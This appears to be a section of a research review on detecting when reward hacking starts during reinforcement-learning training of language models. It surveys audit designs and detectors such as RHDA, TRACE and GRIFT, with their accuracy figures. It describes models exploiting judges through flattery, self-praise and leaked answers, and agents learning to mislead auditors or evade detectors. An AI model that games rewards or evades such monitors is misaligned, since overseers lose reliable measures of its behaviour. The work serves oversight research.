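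A team can test for severe harms separately, with a much lower limit, and use a filter to choose which outputs to audit. If 0.1% of outputs are dangerous, and a filter flags 2% of all outputs and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, then 4.5% of flagged outputs are dangerous. Auditing about 65 flagged outputs then gives a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one. The team still needs to audit some unflagged outputs at random, because an agent may learn a kind of harm that the filter misses. Those audits find such harms no faster than random audits would without a filter, so random auditing is a poor defence against a failure that must never happen.

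### When audit labels return to training

A team that has paid for human labels will want to train on them. If the team rewards the agent for high audit scores, the auditors become a second judge, and the agent learns whatever raises their scores. The betting test remains valid for the gap between the judge's scores and the auditors', but a small gap may then mean that the agent has learned to mislead both.

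Retraining the judge on audit labels carries the same risk as training it on the anchors, so the team should test the new judge only on outputs audited after the retraining. Even if nobody trains on the labels, discarding every checkpoint that causes an alarm favours agents whose exploits the auditors don't notice.

The simplest protection is to reserve some audits for monitoring and use the rest for training, preferably with different people scoring each set. If the team splits a 1% audit rate equally, collecting the 14 monitoring audits needed when 80% of outputs exploit the judge takes 2,800 outputs instead of 1,400.

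## What have training runs shown about finding the onset of reward hacking?

Experimenters who train an agent against a deliberately flawed judge can tell when the agent starts to exploit the flaw, because they also have a better measure of quality. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking, the judge score the proxy reward, and the better measure the gold or reference reward. Several recent methods identify fairly accurately when hacking starts in these experiments, but they all use more than the judge scores, and none limits false alarms while the agent adapts.

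### How proxy and gold rewards separate

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed gold reward model in place of human labellers. They trained judges on its labels and then trained language models against those judges. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the initial one, their formula for the gain in gold reward is

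R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants. The gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, that is at d ≈ 4.5, and the whole gain has gone by d ≈ 12.2. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d at large distances, so its curve doesn't show where the peak is. A team could predict the peak only by fitting α and β to gold rewards from earlier runs.

The pattern also appears when training uses no separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on human preferences and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's outputs. The same formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for output length did not prevent the decline.

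Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar split when they trained models to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the full tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. They date sustained hacking to step 164, when at least a quarter of the programs passed the proxy tests but failed almost all of the full ones. Even a detector that identified this onset exactly would have flagged it about 60 steps after true quality began to fall, because the models had first moved to programs that passed only some of the full tests.

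Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report in *SimHack* that onset times also vary between repeated runs with the same settings. They found that the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine the onset, so they predict a distribution of onset times from a few smaller runs. They compared predictions for different orderings of the same training tasks and found orderings that let models train for 96.6% longer without hacking.

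### A judge with a known bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of onset detection. In rubric-based training, a language model judge scores each output against written criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 to this clean score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the output. The features were particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task.

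To date the onset, they tracked two quantities, each smoothed over five steps:

- the average gap between the total reward and the clean score;
- the share of top-scoring outputs that contained the rewarded feature, according to fixed text-matching rules.

The onset is the first step at which both the gap and the share reach their thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds, using gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 and shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They took the most common result as the reference onset and used the earliest and latest results as its range.

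A gap of 0.08 means 16% of all outputs already earn the bonus, so this onset comes well after the first exploit. By then, exploitation is spreading fast in the two-behaviour model.

The reference onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking began earlier for features that tended to occur in good answers early in training, probably because ordinary learning reinforced them too. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the agent took over 450 steps to exploit it on both datasets. Raising the bonus for particular words in medical answers from 0.3 to 1.0 also brought the onset forward, from step 133 to step 70.

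### How close did the detectors come?

Each detector could read the prompts, outputs, criteria and total scores, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. Wang and colleagues' detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that can inspect outputs from any step, run calculations and record hypotheses. They compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which they ran on several models. The table shows results for both agents on Qwen3.5-plus and for Claude Code on Claude Opus.

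| Exploit and task | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code, Qwen | Claude Code, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 470 |
| Words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 151 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 121 |
| Words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | 110 |
| Tone, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | 90 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | 450 |
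| Total error in steps | | 120 | 198 | 274 |
| Total distance outside the range | | 11 | 80 | 224 |

RHDA's average error was 20 steps. Most of it came from the format run, where the exploit spread gradually and the estimate still fell within the range.

The general-purpose agents dated the onset too early when they mistook an ordinary change in style for the exploit. Opus dated the format exploit 180 steps early, citing Markdown formatting. Claude Haiku dated medical self-praise 302 steps early because answers were getting longer. Agents dated the onset too late when they recognised an exploit only after it had become common. Claude Code dated the word exploit in the instruction-following run more than 100 steps late, both when using Qwen and when using Claude Sonnet.

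RHDA did better by comparing distant steps, forming a hypothesis about the exploit, and then searching for the steps where it became more frequent. A development version that mainly compared the beginning and end of a run put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

A simpler monitor judged each of 16 steps separately, reading the reasoning and answers from three outputs per step. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs. With the total scores added, it again missed three runs, and its total error on the other three rose from 217 to 300 steps.

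These results show how accurately a detector can date the onset of hacking after a run, not how soon it would raise an alarm during one. RHDA had access to the whole run when it estimated the onset, whereas a streaming detector has only the data so far. The comparison also left out the two runs without hacking, so it provides no false-alarm rate. A second version of RHDA dated medical self-praise to within one step but misidentified it as a formatting exploit.

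### Comparing the reward with the true objective

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors, each designed for a different kind of hacking, and tested them on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. On these episodes, the combined system had a precision of 78.4% (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of hacking episodes it caught). A 2026 revision presents the work as "evaluator stress tests"; the design and figures here are from the 2025 version.

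At that hacking rate, these figures imply alarms on about 6% of honest episodes. If 1% of episodes involved hacking, only 12% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. The thresholds were also chosen to maximise performance on the labelled set, although the final tests held out whole combinations of environment and training algorithm.

Two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which a team training against a judge usually can't measure. Removing either one caused the largest drops in F1 score, from 0.80 to about 0.76. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) A standard anomaly detector that used only statistics of the rewards, such as their variance, trend and sudden jumps, scored 0.65. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing scores alone, but the detector classified single episodes instead of looking for a change during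 training.

### Measuring reasoning effort

A shortcut often takes less work than an honest solution. TRACE, a method that Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, uses this difference to detect hacking even when the model's written reasoning looks normal. It has three steps:

1. Cut off the reasoning at several points and make the model answer immediately.
2. Calculate the average proxy reward at each cut-off.
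3. Plot reward against the share of reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.

If a model can earn a reward of 0.9 at every cut-off, the area is 0.9. If it earns nothing until the last fifth of its reasoning, the area is at most 0.2. TRACE flags a response when its area exceeds the initial policy's average.

The experiments used mathematics and programming tasks with planted loopholes. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number, and in another, the checker accepted any negative number. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned to use answers leaked in the prompt, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger language model that read the reasoning. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The length of the reasoning and the policy's distance from its starting point changed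 similarly in hacking and honest runs, so neither measure could be used to detect the hacking.

TRACE depends on an honest initial policy, because early hacking would raise the threshold. It can also give false alarms if training teaches the agent to keep writing after it has found an answer. One model learned to skip its reasoning, which left TRACE nothing to cut off. Exploits such as flattery in an essay may take at least as much reasoning as an honest answer, so the evidence doesn't readily apply to judges of open-ended work.

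### Gradient fingerprints and other internal signals

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIFT, a method that examines how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. It calculates this gradient for a small set of added parameters in five layers, then compresses it into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint. A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. In the experiments, strong language models then inspected the 16 most typical responses in each group to decide which group showed reward hacking.

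On programming tasks with leaked solutions, GRIFT's F1 score was about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a model that read the reasoning. On multiple-choice logic questions, where models could earn rewards by guessing, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. GRIFT had an advantage because only it used the inspected examples. In mathematics, it detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints tested, but its score fell once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the algorithm still tended to divide them into two fairly equal groups. GRIFT would therefore be a poor choice for an agent that had almost completely switched to exploits.

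Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier warning by questioning the model about a fixed set of known exploits. At each checkpoint they measured the share of exploits for which the model recognised that the program was wrong, predicted that the proxy tests would accept it, and explained why. This share passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. They call the threshold descriptive, so the lead time does not test an alarm rule fixed in advance.

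The same signal remained high when hacking nearly stopped. After a hacking model was switched to the full tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its answers to the questions barely changed. When the flawed tests returned, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A monitor that checked only current outputs would have missed the risk that hacking would resume.

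Evidence for other internal signals is more limited. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of hacking often appear in a model's activations before its final output, but it tested only one benchmark. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that the main direction of parameter updates shifted more in a hacking run than in a clean one.

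### Which methods come with an error guarantee?

| Method | Signal beyond the score | What the team must supply |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA | Changes in outputs across the run | Saved outputs and a capable language model |
| Shihab and colleagues | The true objective and the agent's behaviour | A measure of that objective and labelled episodes |
| TRACE | Rewards for answers after shortened reasoning | An honest initial policy |
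| GRIFT | Gradients inside the model | Labels for 16 responses per group |
| Beigi and colleagues | The model's answers about exploits, and its activations | Examples of known exploits |

None of these methods limits the probability of a false alarm over a run in which the agent reacts to past scores. Precision, recall and F1 measure performance on a particular set of responses and can change as the agent changes.

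None of the studies ran CUSUM, ADWIN or an e-process on a training run, and there seems to be no published test of CUSUM or an e-process on one. The nearest example is monitoring classifiers during test-time adaptation, but those classifiers weren't being trained against a judge.

A team could combine the two approaches by betting that the share of flagged outputs exceeds a limit. Suppose a detector flags 6% of honest outputs and 82% of hacks, and the limit is 8%. If hacks make up 10% of outputs, the flagged share is 13.6%, and a well-chosen bet reaches a wealth of 20 after about 170 outputs. The false-alarm guarantee would hold however the agent adapts, but only for the flagged share, not for hacking itself. If harmless learning raised the flagged share of honest outputs from 6% to 10%, the same test would eventually sound an alarm, typically after at least 1,200 outputs. The team could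 check whether the flags were still accurate by having people audit random outputs.

### Planted loopholes and small models

Most of these experiments used loopholes that the experimenters had planted and could switch off. This made the onset measurable but probably also made detection easier. A planted bonus for one word leaves a clear trace in the text, whereas a real judge may have many overlapping biases. Wang and colleagues tested RHDA only on runs with a single added bias. Their clean judge could also have had biases of its own, and exploiting those would have counted as improvement.

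The samples are also small. RHDA detected hacking in all six runs, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. The main language-model experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the TRACE experiments, hacking by stronger models was harder to detect by reading their reasoning.

There is little evidence about what happens when detection affects training. In the GRIFT experiments, the model went through one round of training only on responses that passed the detector. In mathematics, its true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when the responses were chosen at random. But the model had no chance to adapt to repeated filtering. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach an agent to hack only after completing its full reasoning, but they did not test this.
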